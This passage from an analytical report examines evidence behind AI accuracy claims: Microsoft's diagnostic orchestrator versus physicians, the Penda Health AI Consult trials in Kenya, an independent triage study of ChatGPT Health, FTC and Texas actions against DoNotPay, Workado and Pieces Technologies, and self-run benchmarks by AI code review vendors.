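| Orchestrator with o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Orchestrator with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Much of the gap comes from giving generalist doctors specialist problems. Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. A primary care doctor who saw a patient with an unusual cancer would normally recognize that something was seriously wrong and refer the patient to an oncologist, but the scoring gave no credit for this. A diagnosis in the right general category but with a major error in its cause, site or type counted as wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master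 all these cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison.

The physicians also couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Microsoft had a good reason for this rule, since the answers were on the internet, but the rule also removed resources that doctors use every day. An offline textbook, or a search tool that blocked the journal, would have prevented cheating and kept the test more realistic. The AI models had no comparable handicap, because they could still use what they had learned from a vast amount of text. A physician who copied GPT-4o's answers would have scored more than twice the physicians' average.

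Time pressure may also have lowered the physicians' scores. They had no time limit, but they were asked to complete as many cases as possible and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Even the best of them solved only 41%, so more time and better references might not have closed the gap, though it's impossible to tell from the study how much they would have narrowed it.

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the AI results for all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so using the same cases for both would not have reduced the gap between the AI systems and the physicians. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

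A success rate on such cases is weak evidence of how well a system would do in ordinary practice. If, hypothetically, one patient in 200 had a problem this hard, raising the success rate on those patients from 20% to 85.5% would improve a doctor's overall accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. A system that was one point worse than the doctor on everyone else would then be less accurate overall. Microsoft's test can't reveal such a weakness, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues say they couldn't measure false positives for this reason.

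The comparison with doctors also makes Microsoft's orchestrator look more important than it was. o3 alone solved 78.6% of the cases, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between the doctors and the best version. The version without a budget improved on o3 by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, though the improvement from using several panels was significant.

Microsoft's stronger claim is that the cheaper version of its orchestrator matched o3's accuracy at 70% lower cost. But plain o3 was a weak baseline for this comparison, as the human baseline was for accuracy. Microsoft instructed o3 to ask for enough tests and didn't mention cost, while the orchestrator had a role devoted to saving money. Adding a sentence about cost to o3's instructions might have achieved some of the same saving.

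Nori and colleagues disclose nearly all of this. Their abstract compares the system with "generalist physicians", and the limitations section explains the restrictions. The introduction, however, says that the system surpassed "experienced physicians by 4x on accuracy" and does not mention that the physicians had to work without references.

### OpenAI and Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with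 and without AI Consult.

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. After some clinicians left the company, 57 with the tool and 49 without it remained in the study. OpenAI then had 108 doctors review a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors read the notes and scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, with a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. They did not know which group a visit belonged to or that the study concerned an AI tool.

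The error rates below are approximate and calculated from the published reductions. They cover the main study period, March 1 to April 18, 2025. The last two columns show how the reduction changes with the period or the grader.

| Type of error | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month | Reduction when GPT-4.1 graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% | 46.5% |
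| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 21.5% |

This design is much stronger than Ada's or Microsoft's. OpenAI could not choose easy or flattering cases, because the patients were whoever came to the clinics. Random assignment made it unlikely that better clinicians ended up with the tool. The clinicians without it worked as they normally would, so the human baseline was not artificially weak. Unlike a contest between AI and doctors, the study also compared care with and without the product, which is the comparison a clinic needs when deciding whether to buy it.

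OpenAI still paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed seven of the 18 authors. Penda, which employed ten, had built AI Consult and had its own reasons to want it to succeed. OpenAI also chose the 108 doctors, using a selection process from HealthBench, its medical benchmark. This gave it little opportunity to bias the comparison, because the doctors didn't know which visits involved AI.

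The doctors often disagreed about whether a diagnosis contained an error. When two of them reviewed the same visit, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.23, compared with 0.77 for the lawyers' grading in the Stanford study of legal AI. But inconsistent grading affects both groups alike, so it usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one. It is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the result.

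A more serious problem is that the clinicians with AI Consult were also coached to use it, while the other group had no equivalent coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of GPT-4o from that of closer management. In the first month, before the coaching began, the clinicians with AI Consult often ignored its red warnings, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then started telling each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues, and it praised those who used the tool well. The headline reductions come from the period after this began. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the results depended on such efforts.

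The doctors also based their grades on clinicians' notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer could look careless to a reviewer. The largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, where incomplete notes matter most. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in record-keeping rather than care.

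Grades from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a reduction in treatment errors about 70% larger than the doctors' grades did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. One OpenAI model had coached the clinicians on their notes, and another graded those notes. Korom and colleagues also argue that AI graders could make such studies cheaper, since they agreed with doctors more than doctors agreed with each other. But a grader can agree with doctors on most visits and still overrate notes that another model helped to improve.

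*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design that avoids much of this problem. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after seeing an AI model's feedback. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback and which after. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions, so they didn't have to rely on the health workers' notes.

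At Penda, patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for help elsewhere than those who hadn't (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they wanted the medicine.

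The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Penda reviewed 12 safety reports and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died, one in each group, and in both cases AI Consult had produced red warnings that might have helped. The clinician in the group without the tool couldn't see the warnings, and the other clinician may not have seen them because of early technical problems.

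### The second Penda trial

Four days after OpenAI's study ended, a mostly different team began another trial of AI Consult at Penda. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or writing, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Korom and Kiptinness also worked on this trial, and both hold stock options in Penda.

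The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The AI group had more patients at some clinics and fewer at others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

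The tool may still have an effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large improvement to expect from a warning system in clinics that already worked fairly well. Their estimate is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending the trial.

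The trial confirmed that AI Consult improves notes. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. The clinicians in this trial had no extra incentives to use it, so coaching can't fully explain OpenAI's result. But the researchers found no improvement in the specific treatments they checked. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group received correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotics where none were needed, compared with 46% in the other group. With only 315 such patients, the trial could have missed a real improvement.

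The trial's safety results were also less reassuring than those of an earlier check, in which Penda's staff tested a previous version on 100 visits and rated none of its advice as harmful. The Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the newer version and rated 918 as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since red warnings concern the most serious problems. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases.

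These findings do not rule out large benefits for some patients. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are real, but a vendor can collect them for almost any product. Together, the two trials show that AI Consult improves notes. Any benefit to patients is probably small, and neither trial could detect it.

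### Chatbots without a clinician

Clinicians at Penda were trained and could ignore bad advice, but people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home lack that protection. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In February, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published an evaluation of its safety, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent one.

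*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes how the researchers tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians independently classified the cases as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels, but it recommended too little urgency for 52% of emergencies and too much for 65% of non-urgent cases.

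The lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, says in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. It failed where the danger was less obvious, telling patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

Part of this pattern follows from the scale. Advice can err in only one direction at each end, by being too relaxed about an emergency or too cautious about a non-urgent case. A chatbot that tends to say "see a doctor soon" will therefore look best in the middle and worst at both ends. The errors still matter because recognizing the extremes is the main purpose of triage. A comment quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) describes chatbots as "least safe at the clinical extremes".

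The study was free of OpenAI's financial interest, but it has some of the same weaknesses as Ada's. It relied on written cases, and real users might leave out important symptoms or add ones the researchers didn't think of. The 960 responses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 60 cases, which may not be representative. Only some of those cases were emergencies, so a few unusual ones could have moved the 52% considerably.

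OpenAI said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2026). The company is telling users not to rely on it, but doesn't address whether its advice on urgency is right. People worried about a symptom will ask anyway. The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, told Healthcare Brew that people need such tools because access to health care is limited. The outlet also mentions an earlier British study with a different design, in which ordinary chatbots led most users to the wrong level of care.

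The 52% can't be compared directly with the 97% safe advice that Ada reported for its app, because Ada counted advice as safe even if it was one level less urgent than it should have been. But telling someone who needs an emergency department to wait a day or two would have counted as unsafe by Ada's standard too.

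## Accuracy claims that regulators have challenged

Researchers who doubt a company's accuracy figure can run their own test, and a regulator can also ask what evidence the company had when it published the figure. In 2024 and 2025, American regulators challenged the advertising of three AI companies: DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer"; Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text; and Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool that summarizes patient records. All three cases ended in agreements, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

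The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought the DoNotPay and Workado cases under a law against deceptive business practices. The law requires a company to have adequate evidence for an objective performance claim before making it. Someone who reads that a product is "98% accurate" will assume that somebody measured its accuracy, so a company that publishes the number without evidence breaks the law even if a later test confirms it. This requirement usually doesn't cover vague praise, such as calling a product smart.

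The rule puts the burden of proof on the seller, so the regulator doesn't have to build its own benchmark for AI products.

### A robot lawyer that nobody had tested

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, a subscriber who wanted to sue for assault gave the chatbot a short phrase about the incident, and the service produced a half-page letter that repeated the phrase and demanded money. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

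Neither DoNotPay's employees nor hired lawyers had tested the quality of most of its legal features. Its website displayed a quotation, attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, saying that the robot did much the same as human lawyers, but the words came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper hosts young people's writing. Like Paxton AI's use of Stanford's name, the quotation made a seller's claim look like an outsider's judgment.

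The FTC alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time". The lack of tests was enough to support the allegation that it was unsubstantiated, so the FTC did not have to measure how good the letters were.

The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

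The payment equals about 900 subscribers' annual fees, so it probably wouldn't deter a large company. The ban may matter more. DoNotPay had promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 to stop using the "first robot lawyer" slogan, but the FTC found the slogan in the company's advertising in 2023.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), one of the five commissioners who voted for the complaint, rejected the idea that such cases were the start of AI regulation by the FTC. He wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as every other industry. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised something less than a lawyer.

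### A 98% figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado, unlike DoNotPay, advertised a specific accuracy rate, 98.3%, for its AI Content Detector, which judges whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. It said the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had neither built nor trained it. CyberScoop reported that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

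Workado's detector was just 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, according to the FTC. Workado sold it mainly to marketers, students and other writers, but had not tested it on the marketing text and other plain language they usually submitted.

Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* calls 53.2% "a hair better than a coin toss", but also describes it as the share of AI-generated texts that the detector correctly identified. If the second description is right, the figure is recall, and the comparison with a coin toss may be unfair. A detector that catches 53% of AI-written texts would be quite useful if it never flagged human writing, but worthless if it flagged 53% of that too. Either way, the result does not support a claim of 98% accuracy on general text.

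The detector may well have reached 98% accuracy on scholarly abstracts. Workado's mistake would then have been to apply that figure to all kinds of text. If a customer submitted nine blog posts for every abstract, and the detector was right on 98% of the abstracts and 53% of the posts, its accuracy for that customer would be 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 53%, or about 58%.

Under the FTC's final order, Workado can't advertise the effectiveness of a detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The company also has to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The order doesn't require a payment.

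CyberScoop reports that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, also offered a "pro" version of its software that would supposedly make such text undetectable.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies made a claim that was much harder to check. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 for its software, which summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that his investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". He did not publish a corrected rate.

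To interpret the figure, a hospital would need to know what "severe" means. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary that wrongly says a patient was vomiting. This could change the patient's treatment, whereas wrongly saying that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't. Abridge, another company selling AI for medical notes, calls an unsupported statement "major" if most clinicians would expect it to harm care when left uncorrected. This definition is sensible but still leaves a lot to judgment.

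A hallucination rate does not count omissions, which can be more common than hallucinations. In a trial of a summarizing tool called MedAgentBrief, physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries found hallucinations in 2% and omissions in 25% (Stanford, 2026). The summary that caused the most concern left out that a patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. One physician thought this omission was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

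The meaning of the advertised rate also depends on what is being counted. Pieces Technologies (2023) said that its software had written a million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 per patient. One severe error in 100,000 summaries would therefore mean about one for every 7,000 patients. If the rate were instead one severe error in 100,000 individual statements, and each summary contained 20 statements, about one summary in 5,000 would have a severe error.

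Finally, someone has to look for the errors that users don't report. MedAgentBrief wrote 1,274 summaries during its trial, according to TechTarget, so physicians gave no feedback on more than 90% of them. A company that divided the two reported hallucinations by all 1,274 summaries would get a rate of 0.16% instead of 2%. A low percentage of edits by clinicians, which a hospital executive quoted in the 2023 Pieces announcement took as a good sign, can also mean that busy doctors didn't notice false statements.

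To show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need to check about 474,000 summaries.

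Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to check a summary against a patient's full record. Mendel, which has its own hallucination detector, helped run the study, so it had a reason to make manual checking look slow. The last column below still uses the 92-minute figure.

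| Claimed rate of severe errors | Summaries to check, if none has a severe error | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million hours |

One clinician working 2,000 hours a year would need about 230 years to check the claim of 1 in 100,000. Even at five minutes per summary, the check would take more than 12 years. These estimates assume that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice only half, they would need to check twice as many summaries.

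Ordinary studies of medical AI are far too small for such claims. The 100 MedAgentBrief reviews found no severe harm, which shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers judged 1,469 AI responses and found one that was irrelevant to the patient's problem. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4%.

A company can save time by having software pick out suspicious summaries for clinicians to check. It could then estimate how many severe errors the software misses by planting known errors in some summaries. Pieces said in 2023 that it combined "adversarial AI" with human supervision, so it may have done something like this. It had plenty of summaries to test, having produced more than 5.4 million by the time of the Texas case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies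 settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But the 2023 announcement gives only the number of summaries the software wrote and doesn't include how many were checked.

The same announcement gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", a limit 100 times higher than the one Texas later challenged. The rate may really have fallen, since the chief executive said it was dropping rapidly and would soon be below one in a million. Pieces may also have changed its definitions or counting method. A lost or added percent sign could also explain the difference, because the announcement's opening lines give the rate as "<.001", which equals 0.1%, while Fierce Healthcare lists a later claim of "less than 0.001%" for "critical" hallucinations.

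In its settlement with Texas, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully, make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them, and tell customers about known risks and limitations. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if the company asks. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing.

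Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately, according to the HIPAA Journal. In a statement printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of the company's products. It added that it had spent years developing a scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries because there was no industry-wide one.

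Because there is no standard scale, the company can fairly say it didn't violate one. But this also means that a hospital could not have understood the advertised rate without the company's definitions. Paxton, an elected official, had his own reasons to present the case as a victory for patient safety. Without the test data, outsiders can't tell whether the rate was wrong or just poorly supported.

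### True numbers from favorable tests

The rule on evidence requires a company's test to support its claim, but does much less to stop the company from choosing a test that favors its product. Workado could probably have advertised "98% accuracy on scholarly abstracts" if it had evidence for that. The claim might still have been deceptive on a page aimed at bloggers, because a literally true advertisement can mislead. A company that describes its test accurately and prominently faces little legal risk, even if the test heavily favors its product.

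Many of the choices in earlier cases would therefore withstand a regulator's challenge. Ada counted refusals as failures, and Microsoft barred doctors from looking anything up, but both companies disclosed these choices. A claim that relies on an unusual definition, such as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations, is harder to classify, because it can be true as the company defines the term and still mislead readers who assume the ordinary meaning.

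The FTC's substantiation rule applies only to claims companies make, so a vendor that withdraws a bad result from a benchmark has nothing to substantiate. The evidence for a claim doesn't have to come from an independent tester. Workado's order requires the company to keep its evidence but not to publish any of it, so the FTC can inspect the evidence but a buyer comparing two detectors can't.

### Actions in 2026

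In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000, almost five times what DoNotPay paid. The FTC had accused them of falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The case was about whether the service did what the firms said, not about an accuracy percentage.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July has "accuracy" in its title but addresses a different problem. In it, the FTC warns companies that they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's failed 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children.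 Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to return to protecting consumers.

Their objection doesn't apply to cases like Workado's, where the FTC only had to compare an advertised number with the evidence for it. A case about steered outputs, by contrast, could require the FTC to decide what an accurate answer would have been. The proposal would also do little about flattering benchmark results, since a company could choose an easy test without steering its model's outputs.

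Competitors can also sue each other for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. They have a financial interest in the result, but they also have the expertise to spot a slanted test. A competitor generally has to show that a claim is false or misleading, so showing a lack of testing usually isn't enough, though it was against DoNotPay. But if a company advertises that tests prove its claim, a competitor can win by showing that they don't. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over test questions and results that it has refused to publish.

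## AI code review tools that each win their own benchmark

Competitors can also challenge each other's accuracy claims by publishing their own tests. Companies that sell AI code review tools do this often, and each nearly always finishes first in its own test. In 2025 one of them, Greptile, reported that its tool had caught 82% of the bugs in a benchmark. A competitor then tested the tool on the same five software projects and scored it at 45%.

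Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, so that colleagues can check them first. An AI code review tool reads the pull request, often along with related code, and comments on lines that seem faulty. Its users want it to catch real problems without raising many false alarms.

To count missed bugs, a tester needs a list of all the bugs in the code, and programmers disagree about what belongs on it. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026) gives the example of code that doesn't check whether a value is missing, which might be a bug or a deliberate design choice. Security flaws are easier to list because public databases record confirmed ones. For other bugs, testers often use mistakes that programmers later fixed, but this leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

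### Seven benchmarks and seven winners

Greptile's *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)* was one of the earliest of these benchmarks. Augment Code, a competitor, reused Greptile's 50 pull requests in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* (Utture, 2025), and Propel, another competitor, then used Augment's version. Qodo described a larger test in *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*. Entelligence (2026) reused Greptile's five projects with a new list of bugs, and DeepSource's *Benchmarks* covers only security. The details for Propel and Macroscope below come from Jai's survey of the market.

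| Vendor | Size | Source of the bugs | Grader | What the vendor released | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 50 bugs | real bugs, later fixed | a person | the tools' reviews | Greptile, 82% caught |
| Augment | the same 50 pull requests | Greptile's bugs, plus others added by hand | not given | answers and scripts | Augment, 59% F1 |
| Qodo | 580 issues | mostly inserted by a model | a model | pull requests and reviews | Qodo, 60.1% F1 |
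| Propel | Augment's set | as for Augment | not given | not given | Propel, 64% F1 |
| Macroscope | 118 bugs | not given | not given | not given | Macroscope, 48% caught |
| Entelligence | 67 issues | drafted by models, checked by staff | a model | answers | Entelligence, 47.2% F1 |
| DeepSource | 82 vulnerable code samples, 83 repaired ones | real vulnerabilities | a model | graded results | DeepSource, 84.5% F1 |

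Jai, who writes for DeepSource and acknowledges its stake, observed in February 2026 that every vendor that had published a benchmark had won its own. This still seems to be true. Bito also won its own test, according to Atlas' *Evaluation Rubrics and Benchmarks for AI Code Review* (2026). Fluid Attacks, which sells security scanners, did too, according to Moya's *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*.

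GitLab is a partial exception. It advertises fifth place among 20 tools on a benchmark run by the research company Martian, and a score that would put it in the top three on Qodo's benchmark, but it designed neither one.

If seven tools were equally good and the tests were fair, each vendor would win its own test about one time in seven. It would then be very unlikely for all seven to win, unless vendors that lost didn't publish their results. Vendors could also favor their own tools without meaning to, if each builds its product to find the bugs it considers important and then builds its benchmark from the same kinds of bugs.

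Some of the wins also depend on ranking the tools by F1. Entelligence came first on F1 but fourth on recall and third on precision. It led OpenAI's Codex by 1.8 points and found only three more issues.

DeepSource found 73% of the vulnerabilities, while Cursor's Bugbot found 88% but raised more false alarms. Bugbot would lead 0.85 to 0.77 on F2, which gives recall twice the weight of precision.

DeepSource's precision of 100% doesn't show that its tool gives the "signal without noise" that the company advertises. The test counted a comment as a false alarm only if it reported the original vulnerability in code where somebody had already fixed it. A tool could leave ten other wrong comments on every sample and still get 100%.

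### How Greptile scored both 82% and 45%

Greptile picked five open-source projects and found ten bugs in each that programmers later fixed. It recreated the pull requests that had introduced the bugs and had five tools review each one. A tool got credit only if it commented on the faulty code and explained what would go wrong. Greptile's tool caught 41 of the 50 bugs, and Bugbot came second with 29.

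Greptile's 82% catch rate and Bugbot's 58% are imprecise because they are based on 50 bugs. The usual 95% margin of error for a catch rate p measured on n bugs is roughly 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 11 points for Greptile and 14 for Bugbot. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, is 69% to 90% for Greptile and 44% to 71% for Bugbot.

These ranges overlap slightly, but Greptile's lead is still unlikely to be luck, because both tools reviewed the same bugs. Greptile missed only nine, so Bugbot caught at most nine that Greptile missed. If Bugbot caught all nine, Greptile must have caught 21 that Bugbot missed to finish 12 ahead. If the tools were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would happen about 4% of the time. If Bugbot caught fewer of those nine, the result would be even harder to explain by chance.

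Greptile described this lead as detecting "41% more bugs", since 41 bugs is 41% more than 29. In *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025), a later version of its page, Greptile calls its catch rate "41% higher" than Bugbot's. A reader could easily mistake that for a gap of 41 percentage points, but the gap is 24.

Utture, who leads engineering for Augment's review tool, published Augment's results in December 2025. Augment's staff had gone through the same pull requests, added real problems missing from Greptile's list, and scored seven tools against the longer list. The table shows the four tools in both tests, plus Augment's own.

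| Tool | Bugs caught in Greptile's test | Recall in Augment's test | Precision in Augment's test | F1 in Augment's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | not tested | 55% | 65% | 59% |
| Bugbot | 58% | 41% | 60% | 49% |
| Greptile | 82% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 43% | 36% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 34% | 20% | 25% |

Jai contrasts Greptile's 82% with the 45% without saying what the 45% measures. Greptile scored 45% on precision, recall and F1, so comparing the 82% with recall is legitimate. False alarms don't affect recall, so penalties for them can't explain the drop. They did affect the ranking, because Greptile found more of the listed problems than Bugbot but scored lower on F1 after more than half of its comments matched nothing on the list. In its own test, which didn't penalize false alarms, Greptile had rated its tool's level of noise as "high".

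Chance can't explain the drop either. Utture doesn't give the length of Augment's list, but even with only 50 entries, the range around 45% would be 32% to 59%, well below Greptile's 69% to 90%.

The scores probably differ mainly because Greptile measured how often its tool found one particular bug in a pull request, while Augment measured how many of the problems on a longer list the tool found. Martian's benchmark, which derives from the same 50 pull requests, lists 173 problems. If Augment's list was that long, Greptile could have caught the same 41 original bugs plus 37 of the other 123, for a recall of 78 ÷ 173, or 45%. Both companies could then have graded the same comments correctly.

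But a longer list doesn't obviously explain why Greptile's figure fell by 37 points and CodeRabbit's by only one. Greptile chose the original bugs, so they may have suited its tool unusually well. CodeRabbit's tool may also have improved between Greptile's test in July and Augment's in December. The settings may have differed too. Greptile ran every tool on a free trial with default settings, and Utture doesn't say which settings were used. In *An (actually useful) framework for evaluating AI code review tools* (2026), CodeRabbit warned that a vendor can game a comparison by configuring a competitor's tool badly, though there is no evidence that either company did this.

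Augment's list could favor its own tool too. Utture says the staff validated the added problems "against tool outputs", but doesn't say whose. Suppose two tools each find 25 of the 50 bugs on a list, plus 20 real unlisted bugs that the other misses. If a checker adds only the first tool's 20 to the list, that tool's recall rises to 64% (45 of 70) and the other's falls to 36% (25 of 70). Adding all 40 would leave both tools at 50%.

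Still, unfair treatment by Augment probably doesn't fully explain Greptile's result in Augment's test. Entelligence tested the tools on Greptile's five projects using its own list of 67 issues, and Greptile's tool found 31 (46%). Entelligence is also a competitor, but it had no reason to reproduce Augment's result.

Propel probably copied Augment's scores for Greptile (45%) and Bugbot (49%) and added a score for its own tool, since it used Augment's dataset and the two scores match exactly. Atlas nevertheless cites Propel's table as a separate test by "a different referee". Propel also entered its tool after Augment had published the answers, so it could have tuned the tool to them, although nothing shows that it did.

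### Bugs written by models

Qodo took 100 real pull requests and had a language model insert most of the problems the tools were supposed to find. This method can produce a large test cheaply, with most answers known in advance. But the inserted problems may not resemble programmers' mistakes. GitLab's *Eval Dataset Analysis* warns that they may follow patterns that other models are systematically good or bad at detecting. GitLab also sells a code review tool, but the concern is reasonable, and Qodo hasn't shown that a tool's score on inserted bugs predicts its score on natural ones.

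The mix of problems matters at least as much. Qodo inserted one to three functional bugs per pull request, so at most 300 of the 580 problems were inserted bugs. Nearly all the rest were violations of the projects' coding rules. A tool that found every inserted bug but ignored the rules would have had a recall of at most about 52%. Qodo promotes checking code against an organization's own rules as a strength of its product. Every tool could read the rules, so the comparison was fair in that sense, but a buyer who only wants to catch bugs can't learn much from the overall score.

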